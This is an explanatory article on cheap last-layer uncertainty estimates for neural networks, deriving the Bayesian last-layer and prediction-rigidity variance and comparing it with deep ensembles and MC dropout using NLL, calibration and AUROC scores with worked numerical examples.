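# Cheap uncertainty estimates from the last layer of a neural network, compared with ensembles and MC dropout

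## Prediction uncertainty and how it is scored

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how far off each prediction may be. A neural network trained in the ordinary way gives no such estimate. It maps any input to a number or a set of class probabilities, even when the input resembles nothing in its training data. People who act on the predictions want to know which ones to double-check and how large the errors are likely to be. A method can meet one of these needs but not the other, and several of the standard scores don't clearly distinguish between the two.

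### The body and the last layer

Most prediction networks consist of a body and a final linear layer. The body, which holds nearly all the layers, turns the input into a list of numbers called features. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024) note in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks* that the vast majority of regression networks end in such a layer, so a method that needs only the features can be used with almost all of them.

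Suppose a network predicts a building's heating demand from inputs such as wall and roof area, and its body produces two features, which the final layer multiplies by weights 1 and 2 and adds together. A building with features (2, 1) gets the prediction 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. A building with features (10, −3) gets 1×10 + 2×(−3), which is also 4. If every training building had features close to (2, 1), the data would support the first prediction well but barely support the second. The final layer outputs only the weighted sum, so other information about the features is lost, including their distance from the training features.

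A classifier returns probabilities, but it can be more confident about inputs unlike its training data. Its final layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total. Logits of 4 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.982. If every feature doubles, as might happen for an input well outside the training range, the logits become 8 and 0, ignoring any constant term, and the probability rises to 0.9997. Middling probabilities are also hard to interpret. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) observes that they do not distinguish an inherently difficult problem from a model that had too little training.

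### Noise in the outcomes and gaps in the data

Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcomes. Two buildings with the same walls and roof use different amounts of heat because their occupants set the thermostat differently, and training on a thousand more buildings would not remove that variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. A network trained only on brick houses may predict heat use poorly for a glass tower, and adding a few dozen glass towers to the training set would remove much of that error.

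In regression the two parts add up. Write f(x) for the true function, f̂(x) for the network's estimate of it and y for the observed outcome. The error is then

y − f̂(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)],

where the first bracket is noise and the second is the network's own mistake. The boundary can move, however. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and its inputs. If someone records the thermostat settings, part of the noise in the heating example becomes something a network can learn.

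Several methods try to estimate the epistemic part. A deep ensemble uses several networks trained separately from different random starts, and the uncertainty is high where their predictions disagree. MC dropout (Monte Carlo dropout) runs one network several times on the same input, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. The last-layer variance comes from the features of one trained network. It is large when a new input's features point in a direction that was rare among the training features. A single constant, the scale factor, converts the raw value into units of squared error, and users fit it on held-out data (data not used in training).

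### The scores

Nobody observes uncertainty directly. A test set contains outcomes, so the scores have to compare the uncertainty with the errors that actually occurred.

For regression the usual choice is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL). It treats the prediction μ and the variance σ² as a bell curve, and it is low when the curve puts high density on the true outcome y:

NLL = ½ [ (y − μ)²/σ² + log σ² + log 2π ].

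Researchers average the negative log-likelihood over the test set, and lower is better. (Many papers flip the sign and report the log-likelihood, where higher is better.) If the mean of a Gaussian prediction misses by 2, a standard deviation of 2 scores 2.11, while a standard deviation of 1 scores 2.92 and one of 8 scores 3.03, so the score penalizes both overconfidence and excessive caution. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives a good argument for the score by showing that, on a large enough test set, the model with the lower average score has the predictive distribution closer to the true one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

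Expected calibration error (ECE) is the common score for classifiers. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. For example, a classifier might make 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.8, of which 90 are right. The ECE is 0.10 if the two groups are in separate bins, but zero if they share one, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.85. Gillis and Trappenberg list this sensitivity to binning among the score's known weaknesses. A similar score for regression is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals, which should be 95% for 95% intervals.

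The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well an uncertainty estimate separates two groups, such as right and wrong predictions. For these groups, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher variance than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the wrong predictions have variances 0.9 and 0.4 and the right ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong prediction has the higher variance in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

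The same count works with unfamiliar inputs in place of wrong predictions. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compares unfamiliar inputs only with familiar inputs that the network classified correctly. A familiar input that the network gets wrong should have a high variance, and including it would count that variance as a fault. Comparing different networks on the right-versus-wrong version needs care, because each network makes its own mistakes and some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

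For regression, where errors vary in size, rank correlation plays a similar role. It ranks the test inputs by variance and by error, then measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. With variances 1, 2, 3, 4 and squared errors 1, 4, 2, 9, only the middle two inputs swap places, and the correlation is 0.8. Even a perfect variance would score below 1 on a real test set, because the variance describes the typical size of an error, and an individual error can be close to zero by chance. In their plots for molecules, Bigi and colleagues average out this chance variation by grouping test samples with similar variances, 100 at a time, and comparing each group's variance with its mean squared error.

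### Ranking errors and sizing them

AUROC and rank correlation depend only on the order of the variance estimates, so multiplying every variance by 100 changes neither score. NLL and coverage also depend on the size of the estimates, so an estimate can do well on one pair of scores and badly on the other. Suppose half the test inputs are easy, with normally distributed errors of variance 1, and half are hard, with variance 9. Estimates of 100 and 900 would have the same AUROC and rank correlation as the true variances, but a worse NLL and prediction intervals that contain the true value too often.

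| Variance estimate | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Ranks hard above easy? | Outcomes inside 95% intervals | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 9 | yes | 95% | 1.97 |
| Right order, wrong size | 0.01 | 0.09 | yes | 16% | 49.2 |
| Right average size, no order | 5 | 5 | no | 93% | 2.22 |

Multiplying the correctly ordered estimate by a constant would fix its very poor coverage and NLL. The constant estimate scores nearly acceptably on both, but no rescaling can make it larger for hard inputs than for easy ones. A single fitted constant can therefore be enough to set the scale of the last-layer variance, but the ordering has to come from the features. For the same reason, good calibration alone is weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate is useful. For example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns confidence 0.8 to every prediction has an ECE of zero but an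 AUROC of 0.5.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, construct an example much like the constant estimate, in which 68% intervals contain 65% of the outcomes but are too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. They add that users can tune the noise level in MC dropout until the coverage is correct, so good coverage on similar test data is unsurprising.

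### Why outcomes test epistemic uncertainty poorly

A score computed from noisy outcomes evaluates only the total predicted uncertainty, which combines noise and epistemic uncertainty. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that a method with a poor epistemic estimate can therefore still score best if its noise estimate is good or if the two errors cancel. Deshpande and colleagues demonstrate a related problem by drawing data whose noise grows with the input, then fitting a straight line under the false assumption that the noise is constant. The exact Bayesian calculation puts the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. Approximations that inflate the uncertainty about the slope get a higher log-likelihood because their wider predictions account for noise that the model left out. The best-scoring one puts the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, so an analyst who trusted the score could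 no longer conclude that the slope differs from zero.

Scoring is also difficult because epistemic errors are not independent across inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with a line through the origin, y = ax plus noise. If the interval for the slope a contains the true slope, the resulting intervals for the line contain the true line everywhere. Otherwise they miss it everywhere except at the origin. Even a test set with a million points is therefore a single trial of whether the intervals cover the true line. Their remedy is simulated data, where the true function is known and the whole experiment can be run many times.

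Hoarau proposes a test for classifiers that produce several predictions per input, such as ensembles: the variance among the predictions should equal their average squared distance from the true class frequency. If the members predict 0.6 and 0.8 and the true frequency is 0.7, both quantities are 0.01 and the classifier passes. If the true frequency is 0.8, the variance is still 0.01 but the average squared distance is 0.02, so it fails. However, the average squared distance always equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean prediction, so the test only checks whether the mean is right within each group of inputs that receive the same predictions. Identical, well-calibrated members would therefore pass with no epistemic uncertainty.

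### How accuracy enters the log-likelihood

The NLL depends on the error (y − μ)² as well as the predicted variance, so a more accurate network can get a better (lower) NLL even if its variance estimate is worse. For example, a network whose errors have variance 1 but which predicts a variance of 4 has an average NLL of 1.74, while one whose errors have variance 9 and which correctly predicts 9 averages 2.52. Sluijterman and colleagues find this ambiguity in the original MC dropout paper, where dropout's log-likelihood was at least as good as that of the other methods on all ten benchmark datasets, but its prediction error was also lower on nine of them.

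On Energy, a benchmark of 768 buildings, Bigi and colleagues report an NLL of 0.69 for their last-layer variance, 1.38 for a deep ensemble and 1.99 for MC dropout. The root-mean-square errors are 0.49, 2.09 and 1.66. If each network instead used one constant variance equal to its own mean squared error, its NLL would be the logarithm of its root-mean-square error plus 1.42. That gives roughly 0.71 for the last-layer network, 2.16 for the ensemble and 1.93 for dropout. These figures are rough because the published numbers are averages over 20 random splits of the data. The last-layer variance barely improved on a constant, while the ensemble's variances improved on theirs by almost 0.8, so the last-layer network scored better because its predictions were more accurate. Bigi and colleagues suggest this is partly because their network trains on squared error alone, whereas the ensemble trains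 on the NLL, which tends to improve the NLL but make predictions somewhat less accurate.

One way to compare only the variances is to hold the predictions fixed. Wilson and colleagues do this for classifiers by giving every method the logits of the same trained network. They divide each logit by √(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² is the logit's variance, so high variance brings the class probabilities closer together. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88 with no variance and 0.73 with a variance of 8 on each logit. This lower confidence worsens the score slightly when the network is right and improves it by more when the network is wrong, so a method scores better if its variance is high where the network makes mistakes. The comparison leaves out an advantage of ensembles, whose averaged predictions are often more accurate than those of a single network.

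## Reading a variance from the last layer

Unlike the averaging in an ensemble, the last-layer variance leaves a regression network's predictions exactly as they were, and the network needs no retraining.

Much of the case for the method is that it can be applied to a network that is already trained. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, recommend post hoc methods of this kind to people who have a working network and don't want to lose accuracy. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, add that the network can even be a pretrained one downloaded from elsewhere. The mathematics is also simple, because a final linear layer performs linear regression on the features, and statisticians have long had an exact formula for the uncertainty of a linear regression.

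### Linear regression on frozen features

From here on, f stands for the vector of features that the body produces for an input, not for the true function. The final layer's weights are w, so the prediction is the weighted sum fᵀw. If the layer also adds a constant, f has one extra entry that always equals 1.

Now freeze the body and treat only w as uncertain. Assume that each outcome equals fᵀw plus Gaussian noise of variance β. Assume also that, before any data arrive, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance γ. After training on inputs whose features form the rows of F, with outcomes y, the log-probability of a weight vector w is, up to a constant,

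−(1/2β) [ |y − Fw|² + ς²|w|² ], where ς² = β/γ.

This is quadratic in w, so the weights still have a Gaussian distribution. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix in the quadratic term:

Cov(w) = β(FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹.

The prediction for a new input multiplies these uncertain weights by the known numbers f, which gives it the variance

fᵀ Cov(w) f = β fᵀ(FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹f.

*Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (Fiedler and Lucia, 2023) sets out this calculation and adds β once more to get the variance of a new outcome, including its noise. Users usually replace the β in front with the scale factor α².

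In this derivation, the ridge term ς² is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the weights, so noisier data or a narrower prior makes it larger.

The variance formula does not contain the outcomes y, so two datasets with the same features but very different outcomes give the same raw variance. Outcomes affect the variance only indirectly, through the training of the body and the fitting of α² and ς². Leaving y out of the formula also makes networks with several outputs easy to handle. Fiedler and Lucia use one feature matrix for all outputs and give each output its own noise level.

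The derivation centres the weights on their Bayesian estimate, (FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹Fᵀy. A trained final layer has exactly these weights only if training has fully minimised the squared error plus a matching penalty on large weights. The post hoc method keeps the trained weights either way, so the prediction does not change.

### Forcing a prediction to a new value

Bigi and colleagues reach the same formula without starting from a prior. They take a trained network and one new input, force the prediction for that input to a different value, and work out how much the training loss must rise. The more the loss rises for a given change, the more tightly the training data constrain the prediction. Bigi and colleagues call this resistance to change the prediction rigidity.

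The trained weights w₀ sit at a minimum of the loss, so for a small change d in the weights the loss rises by about ½dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Let g be the gradient of the new input's prediction with respect to the weights. Moving the prediction by δ requires gᵀd = δ. Many weight changes satisfy this, and the cheapest one follows from the method of Lagrange multipliers:

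1. At the cheapest change, Hd = λg for some number λ, so d = λH⁻¹g.
2. The requirement gᵀd = δ then gives λ = δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g).
3. Substituting d into ½dᵀHd gives a loss increase of ½δ² / (gᵀH⁻¹g).

The rigidity is the curvature of this last expression in δ, 1/(gᵀH⁻¹g), and its reciprocal, gᵀH⁻¹g, serves as the variance. The last layer's prediction is fᵀw, so g is f. If the loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of ½ς²‖w‖² on the weights, H is FᵀF + ς²I. This again gives fᵀ(FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹f, which is multiplied by α² to put it in the right units.

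The idea comes from chemistry, where networks often predict a molecule's energy as a sum of contributions from its atoms. Nobody can measure one atom's contribution, but the contribution's rigidity shows how firmly the training data determine it. *Prediction rigidities for data-driven chemistry* (2024) describes separate rigidities for whole predictions, for additive components and for single atomic environments, all calculated with the same formula but a different g.

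The rigidity version also adapts to other losses. In their tests on molecules, Bigi and colleagues divide each squared error by the number of atoms. A molecule with 20 atoms therefore adds half as much curvature as one with 10 atoms and the same features.

### The Laplace approximation

The two derivations agree because both describe the same Gaussian. In the Bayesian reading, the training loss is a negative log probability, up to a constant, so a weight change d that raises the loss by ½dᵀHd multiplies the probability by exp(−½dᵀHd). This gives a Gaussian over the weights with covariance H⁻¹. Using it in place of the true distribution of the weights is the Laplace approximation. Converting the loss increase from the rigidity calculation in the same way gives exp(−½δ²/(gᵀH⁻¹g)), a Gaussian over the prediction with variance gᵀH⁻¹g.

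Applied to every weight in a network, this approximation has a technical problem. The exact Hessian of the loss has two parts:

H = Σ (slope of the loss) × (second derivatives of the prediction) + Σ (curvature of the loss) × ggᵀ,

where both sums run over the training examples, and the slope and curvature are with respect to the prediction. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the second sum. For squared error the slope is proportional to the residual, so the first sum is small when the network fits well. It can still do damage. Take a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, with u = v = 1. For an input of 1 and an outcome of 0.5, the exact Hessian of half the squared error is [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 1]], which has an eigenvalue of −0.5. Inverting it would give some combination of the weights a negative variance. The Gauss–Newton matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], with eigenvalues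 2 and 0. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) gives this as the reason for using such a matrix, since a Gaussian's covariance cannot have negative eigenvalues.

The last layer avoids this problem because the prediction is linear in w. Its second derivatives are zero, so the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the exact Hessian, as Daxberger and colleagues point out. Linearising the prediction also introduces no error. With squared error and frozen features, the loss is exactly quadratic in w, so the Laplace approximation is exact too. Freezing the features is still an approximation because it ignores uncertainty about them, which Gillis and Trappenberg list as a limitation of the method.

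Laplace published the approximation in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992 in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Snoek, Rippel and colleagues, 2015) was an early and influential use of a Bayesian last layer, with the uncertainty helping to choose which experiment to run next. Kristiadi and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for classifiers in 2020. In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues released laplace, a software library that by default treats only the last layer as uncertain. Bigi and colleagues added the rigidity derivation in 2024, along with a justification based on very wide networks.

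### The procedure

For a regression network, the computation takes three steps.

1. Run the training inputs through the network once. For each input, add the matrix ffᵀ to a running total, which ends up equal to FᵀF.
2. Add ς² to the diagonal and invert the matrix.
3. For each new input, take f from the ordinary forward pass, compute fᵀ(FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹f and multiply by α².

The running total has one row and one column per feature, so its size does not grow with the training set, and there is no need to store F. Bigi and colleagues compare the third step to running one extra layer.

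They choose ς² and α² by trying a grid of values on the validation data. The ridge term is needed because FᵀF may have no inverse, for instance when the training set contains too few distinct examples. It also represents whatever kept the weights small during training. In their experiments, the best ς² was close to zero for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and relatively large for networks trained with it. Leaving the final layer's constant out of the calculation gave very similar uncertainties.

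Chemists now use the variance to clean training data as well as to check predictions. In *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning*, Malosso, Bigi and colleagues (2026) assembled quantum-mechanical energy calculations for structures covering 102 chemical elements. Some of these calculations converged to a wrong solution. To find them, they trained a preliminary network and removed every structure whose energy error was more than three times the predicted uncertainty, reasoning that a large error in a well-covered region suggests a faulty reference value. This filter cut the dataset from 383,822 structures to 362,646. It can also remove correct calculations where the variance is too low. They published the discarded structures, partly because these are likely to be hard cases.

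### Which directions get a high variance

Suppose a network has two features, and its training set contains 100 inputs with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1). Then FᵀF = diag(100, 1). If ς² = 1, the matrix to invert is diag(101, 2), so the raw variance for an input with features (a, b) is a²/101 + b²/2.

| Features | Raw variance | Loss increase if the prediction moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|
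| (1, 0) | 0.0099 | 50.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| (10, 0) | 0.99 | 0.505 |

The input with features (0, 1) has about 50 times the variance of the input with features (1, 0), because only one training example constrains the second weight. Nearly all the variance of (1, 1) also comes from the second feature. Variance also depends on the length of the feature vector. The input (10, 0) points in the direction the training data covers best, but it has a higher variance than (0, 1) because a small error in the first weight is multiplied by ten.

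Training features rarely line up with the axes like this, but the same picture holds after a rotation. The eigenvectors of FᵀF are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared training features along its direction. If f has component cₖ along the direction with eigenvalue λₖ, the raw variance is

Σₖ cₖ² / (λₖ + ς²).

If the training features have large components along a direction, its eigenvalue is large and it contributes little to the variance. If they have no component along it, its eigenvalue is zero and it contributes cₖ²/ς².

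For example, suppose the training set consists of 100 buildings, all with features (2, 1), and ς² = 1. The eigenvalue is 500 along (2, 1) and zero in the perpendicular direction. The two buildings from the previous section, with features (2, 1) and (10, −3), then have raw variances of 0.01 and 51.3, although the final layer's output is the same for both.

Fiedler and Lucia give a more intuitive account of the same quantity. Try to build the new feature vector as a weighted combination of the training vectors, with a residual for whatever the combination cannot reach. The cost is the sum of the squared weights plus the squared length of the residual divided by ς², and the raw variance equals the lowest possible cost. The familiar building is the plain average of the 100 training vectors, at a cost of 100 × (1/100)² = 0.01. The closest that any combination can get to (10, −3) is (6.8, 3.4),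 and the squared length of the residual is 51.2, which accounts for almost all of the variance. (Fiedler and Lucia's version includes a constant feature, so their weights must also add up to one.)

The variance for unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the ridge term ς². Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 would barely change the familiar building's variance but would raise the unfamiliar one's from 51 to over 5,000. The training data help little in choosing its value, because no training vector has a residual. In a small example with three training points, Fiedler and Lucia found that changing the ridge term had no visible effect on the log-likelihood at those points, but lowering it considerably improved the log-likelihood at test points until the predictive distribution became too wide. They therefore choose the ridge term using separate validation data.

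However, the variance does not measure distance from the training data. If the layer has no constant term, an input whose features are all zero gets a variance of zero, even if no training input had features near zero. This is because its prediction is zero whatever the weights are.

The formula can also be written as a starting uncertainty minus what the data have removed:

γ [ fᵀf − fᵀFᵀ(FFᵀ + ς²I)⁻¹Ff ].

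This is the variance of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, in which the covariance between two inputs is proportional to the dot product of their feature vectors. Wilson and colleagues use this equivalence to compare last-layer and full-network methods. With γ = 1, the input (0, 1) in the table starts with a variance of 1, which its single training example reduces to 0.5. The Gaussian process version inverts a matrix with one row per training example instead of one per feature, so it is only practical for small datasets.

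### Classifiers

A classifier's usual loss, cross-entropy, is not quadratic, so the curvature depends on the predicted probabilities. For one training example with true class t and logits z, the loss is

−z_t + log Σₘ exp(zₘ).

The true class enters only through the first term, which is linear and has no curvature. Differentiating the second term twice gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. To get from logits to weights, each entry of this matrix has to multiply a full copy of ffᵀ, an operation called the Kronecker product and written ⊗. *DyKAF* (2025) derives the result for a linear layer. Summed over the training examples, it is

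H = Σ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ ffᵀ.

Adding the ridge term and inverting gives the covariance of all the final-layer weights. The logits are linear in these weights, so they are Gaussian too. The variance of a class's logit is fᵀSf, where S is the covariance block for that class's weights.

With two classes and a single logit, each training example contributes p(1 − p)ffᵀ to the curvature. An example with p = 0.5 has weight 0.25, and one with p = 0.99 has weight 0.0099. *DLCFT* (2022) shows that, with any number of classes, the curvature shrinks to zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1. A classifier that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has very little curvature, and the ridge term mostly determines the variance.

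For instance, suppose 100 training inputs have features (1, 0) and the network classifies each with probability 0.99, while no training input uses the second feature. The total curvature along the first feature is only 0.99. With a ridge term of ς² = 1, the logit variance is 0.50 along the first feature and 1 along the second, a far weaker contrast than regression would give. With ς² = 0.01, the variances are 1 and 100. The ridge term therefore needs more care in classification than in regression. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a weaker prior, which means a smaller ridge term, always lowers confidence in the two-class case, but they warn that too weak a prior makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs too.

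### From logit variance to probabilities

The last step is to turn an uncertain logit into a probability. For two classes, this means averaging the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) over a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, and that average has no exact formula. The probit correction replaces the logistic function with a curve of nearly the same shape, the cumulative Gaussian Φ(a√(π/8)), whose average has an exact formula. Converting back to the logistic function gives the adjustment from the previous section, which divides the logit m by √(1 + πv/8).

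Kristiadi and colleagues trace the correction to work by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen in 1990 and MacKay in 1992. In the example above, an input with a logit of 4.6 would have a probability of 0.99 without the correction. With ς² = 0.01, the corrected probability is 0.98 if the input lies in the familiar direction and 0.67 if it lies in the unused one.

The correction also limits how confident a classifier can become as its features grow. For example, a logit of 4 with a variance of 8 gives a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.98 without the correction. If the features double, the logit doubles to 8 and the variance quadruples to 32, so the probability rises only to 0.90. It never exceeds 0.91, however large the features become, because the logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that two-class networks built from ReLU units, which output zero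 for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have such a limit. The theorem guarantees that confidence stays below 1 far from the data, but not that it falls to 0.5, and the limit can still be close to 1 if the weight covariance is small.

With two classes, the correction never changes the predicted class, because dividing a logit by a positive number cannot change its sign. Kristiadi and colleagues contrast this with MC dropout, which can move the boundary between the classes. With more than two classes, the correction can change the prediction, because the usual extension divides each logit by its own factor. It also ignores correlations between logits. For example, if the two leading logits are 3 and 2.5, with variances 8 and 0, they become 1.47 and 2.5, and the predicted class changes. A user can keep the original class labels and use only the corrected confidence.

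### Diagonal and Kronecker-factored shortcuts

In regression, the matrix to invert has one row per feature, but in classification it has one row for every combination of class and feature. With 1,000 classes and 512 features, that is 512,000 rows and about 262 billion entries, which makes the matrix hard to store and even harder to invert.

The simplest shortcut keeps only the diagonal, which here means 512,000 numbers. It discards the correlations between features, which can be most of the information. In the heating example, where all 100 training buildings have features (2, 1), the diagonal of FᵀF is (400, 100). This gives the familiar building a variance of 0.02 and the unfamiliar one 0.34, compared with 0.01 and 51.3 from the full matrix. The diagonal shows that the training buildings had both features, but not that the features were always in the same proportion.

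The Kronecker-factored shortcut stores two smaller matrices, the average of diag(p) − ppᵀ over the training examples and the average of ffᵀ, and uses their Kronecker product in place of the average of the individual products. In the example with 1,000 classes, this takes about 1.3 million numbers. The shortcut preserves correlations between features but loses the link between an example's features and its confidence. Suppose 100 training inputs have features (1, 0) and probability 0.99, and four have features (0, 1) and probability 0.5. The exact curvatures along the two features are 0.99 and 1. The factored version gives every example the same average weight, which produces curvatures of 1.91 and 0.08, so it greatly understates the contribution of the four uncertain examples.

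Daxberger and colleagues compared the options on a small image classifier trained on pictures of clothing, with three training runs for each. The average log-likelihood, where higher is better, was −0.302 for the diagonal, −0.282 for the Kronecker version and −0.285 for the full matrix. The AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones was 0.832, 0.836 and 0.876, respectively. They conclude that the Kronecker version performs about as well as the full matrix, and it is the default in their library. The log-likelihoods support that conclusion, but the Kronecker version's AUROC was much closer to the diagonal's than to the full matrix's. Wilson and colleagues also consider these shortcuts harmful to performance, and they draw samples from the Gaussian instead of storing its covariance when a network has many classes.

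### Sampling final layers

When a quantity depends on several predictions, its uncertainty depends on how their errors are related as well as on the variance of each prediction. Suppose two buildings both have features (0, 1) in the example from the table, so that each prediction has a variance of 0.5 with α² = 1. The two predictions rely on the same uncertain weight, so their errors are identical. The variance is therefore 2 for the combined heating demand and 0 for the difference. Treating the errors as independent would give 1 in both cases.

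For sums and differences, the covariance α² f₁ᵀ(FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹f₂ between two predictions solves the problem. For more complicated quantities, Bigi and colleagues draw whole final layers from the Gaussian

w ~ N(w₀, α²(FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹).

A sampled last layer has weights w₀ + αAz, where w₀ is the trained weights, z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and A is a matrix with AAᵀ = (FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹. In the two-feature example, the first weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the second with 0.71. Each sampled layer works with the existing body. The user calculates the derived quantity once with each sampled layer, and the spread of the results is the quantity's uncertainty. This includes the correlations between predictions, because each sampled layer makes all of its predictions with the same weights.

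Sampling only the last layer's weights is safer than sampling all the weights in a Laplace approximation over the whole network. Daxberger and colleagues report that sampling all the weights can give poor predictions. Earlier work attributes this to using the sampled weights in the original nonlinear network when the Gauss–Newton covariance belongs to a linearised one. The last layer is already linear, so this mismatch does not arise. For classifiers, sampling can also replace the probit correction, although Daxberger and colleagues found that the correction consistently did as well or better.

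Last-layer ensembles of this kind are well suited to simulations of materials, which call the network at every step and compute properties, such as a melting point, that depend on all of those predictions together. *PET-MAD, a lightweight universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling* (2025) describes a network that predicts the energies of atomic structures. Its developers sampled 128 final layers and used these ensembles to estimate the uncertainty of simulation results for gallium arsenide, a semiconductor.

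Simulations also need forces, which are derivatives of the energy with respect to the atoms' positions. Each sampled layer defines its own energy function and so its own forces, but the force uncertainties are not always good. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) compares sampled layers with a shallow ensemble, a network with several final layers that share one body and are learned during training. The shallow ensemble gave reliable uncertainties in every experiment, while the last-layer variance computed from energies alone was sometimes unreliable. Including forces in the curvature and then fine-tuning the sampled layers greatly improved their uncertainties. When training time is limited, the paper still recommends training a shallow ensemble on energies first and then fine-tuning the whole model, which gives up the advantage of adding uncertainty estimates after training.

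## The case for ensembles and MC dropout

The sampled final layers described above share one body, so they all use the same features. Training the same network again from a different random start would produce different features and, for some inputs, quite different predictions. Last-layer variance leaves out this source of uncertainty. Deep ensembles and MC dropout include it because they vary the body as well as the last layer and measure how much the predictions change.

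### How a deep ensemble works

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) sets out the standard recipe, which has three steps for regression.

1. Give the network two outputs, a mean μ and a noise variance σ², and train it on the negative log-likelihood instead of the squared error.
2. Train M such networks independently on the whole training set. Each starts from its own random weights and goes through the data in its own random order.
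3. For a new input, average the M means to get the prediction μ*, and compute the variance

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)².

The first sum estimates the noise in the outcomes, and the second measures how much the members' predictions differ, which serves as the epistemic uncertainty. If five members predict a heating demand of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, each with a noise variance of 3, the ensemble predicts 20 with a variance of 3 + 2 = 5. For classification, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities.

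The noise output is needed because the networks in an ensemble can agree closely about the mean of very noisy data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed this on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise. They trained five networks on squared error and used only the disagreement between them as the variance. This gave worse uncertainty estimates than networks that learned the variance. Combining several networks helped most far from the training points.

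Older ensemble methods train each member on a bootstrap sample, which is a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their results worse, probably because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Random initial weights and random ordering of the data already made the networks different enough. Adding slightly perturbed inputs to the training data helped on some datasets but was not essential.

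The default ensemble has five members, so its variance estimate is rough. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, the usual sample variance falls between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true value in 95% of cases. Suppose the true variance is twice as high for one input as for another, and the predictions for the two vary independently. Five members will rank the two inputs wrongly about 26% of the time. Dividing by M rather than M − 1, as the formula above does, also makes the variance 20% too small on average. The last-layer formula has no sampling noise of this kind, although its value depends on which network the user trained.

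### How MC dropout works

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting. During training, each hidden unit outputs zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, and every training step uses a new random selection of units, called a mask. Users normally turn dropout off before making predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the network T times on the same input with a new mask each time, take the average output ȳ as the prediction, and compute the variance

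(1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)² + 1/τ,

where 1/τ is a noise variance that is the same for every input.

Their justification comes from variational inference. The exact Bayesian distribution of a deep network's weights is too complicated to compute, so variational inference looks for the closest distribution q within a simpler family. In Gal and Ghahramani's family, q consists of fixed weight matrices whose columns switch to zero at random. Finding the closest q means minimising

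−E_q[ log p(outcomes | inputs, weights) ] + KL(q ‖ prior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A dropout training step draws a random mask and computes the loss with it, which gives a one-sample estimate of the expectation. The KL term reduces approximately to ordinary weight decay. Anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore already minimised this objective, and needs only to keep the masks on at prediction time.

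In one demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used them to predict a value far outside the period covered. With dropout off, a network gave an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. The value was still implausible with dropout on, but the predictions varied widely from one pass to the next.

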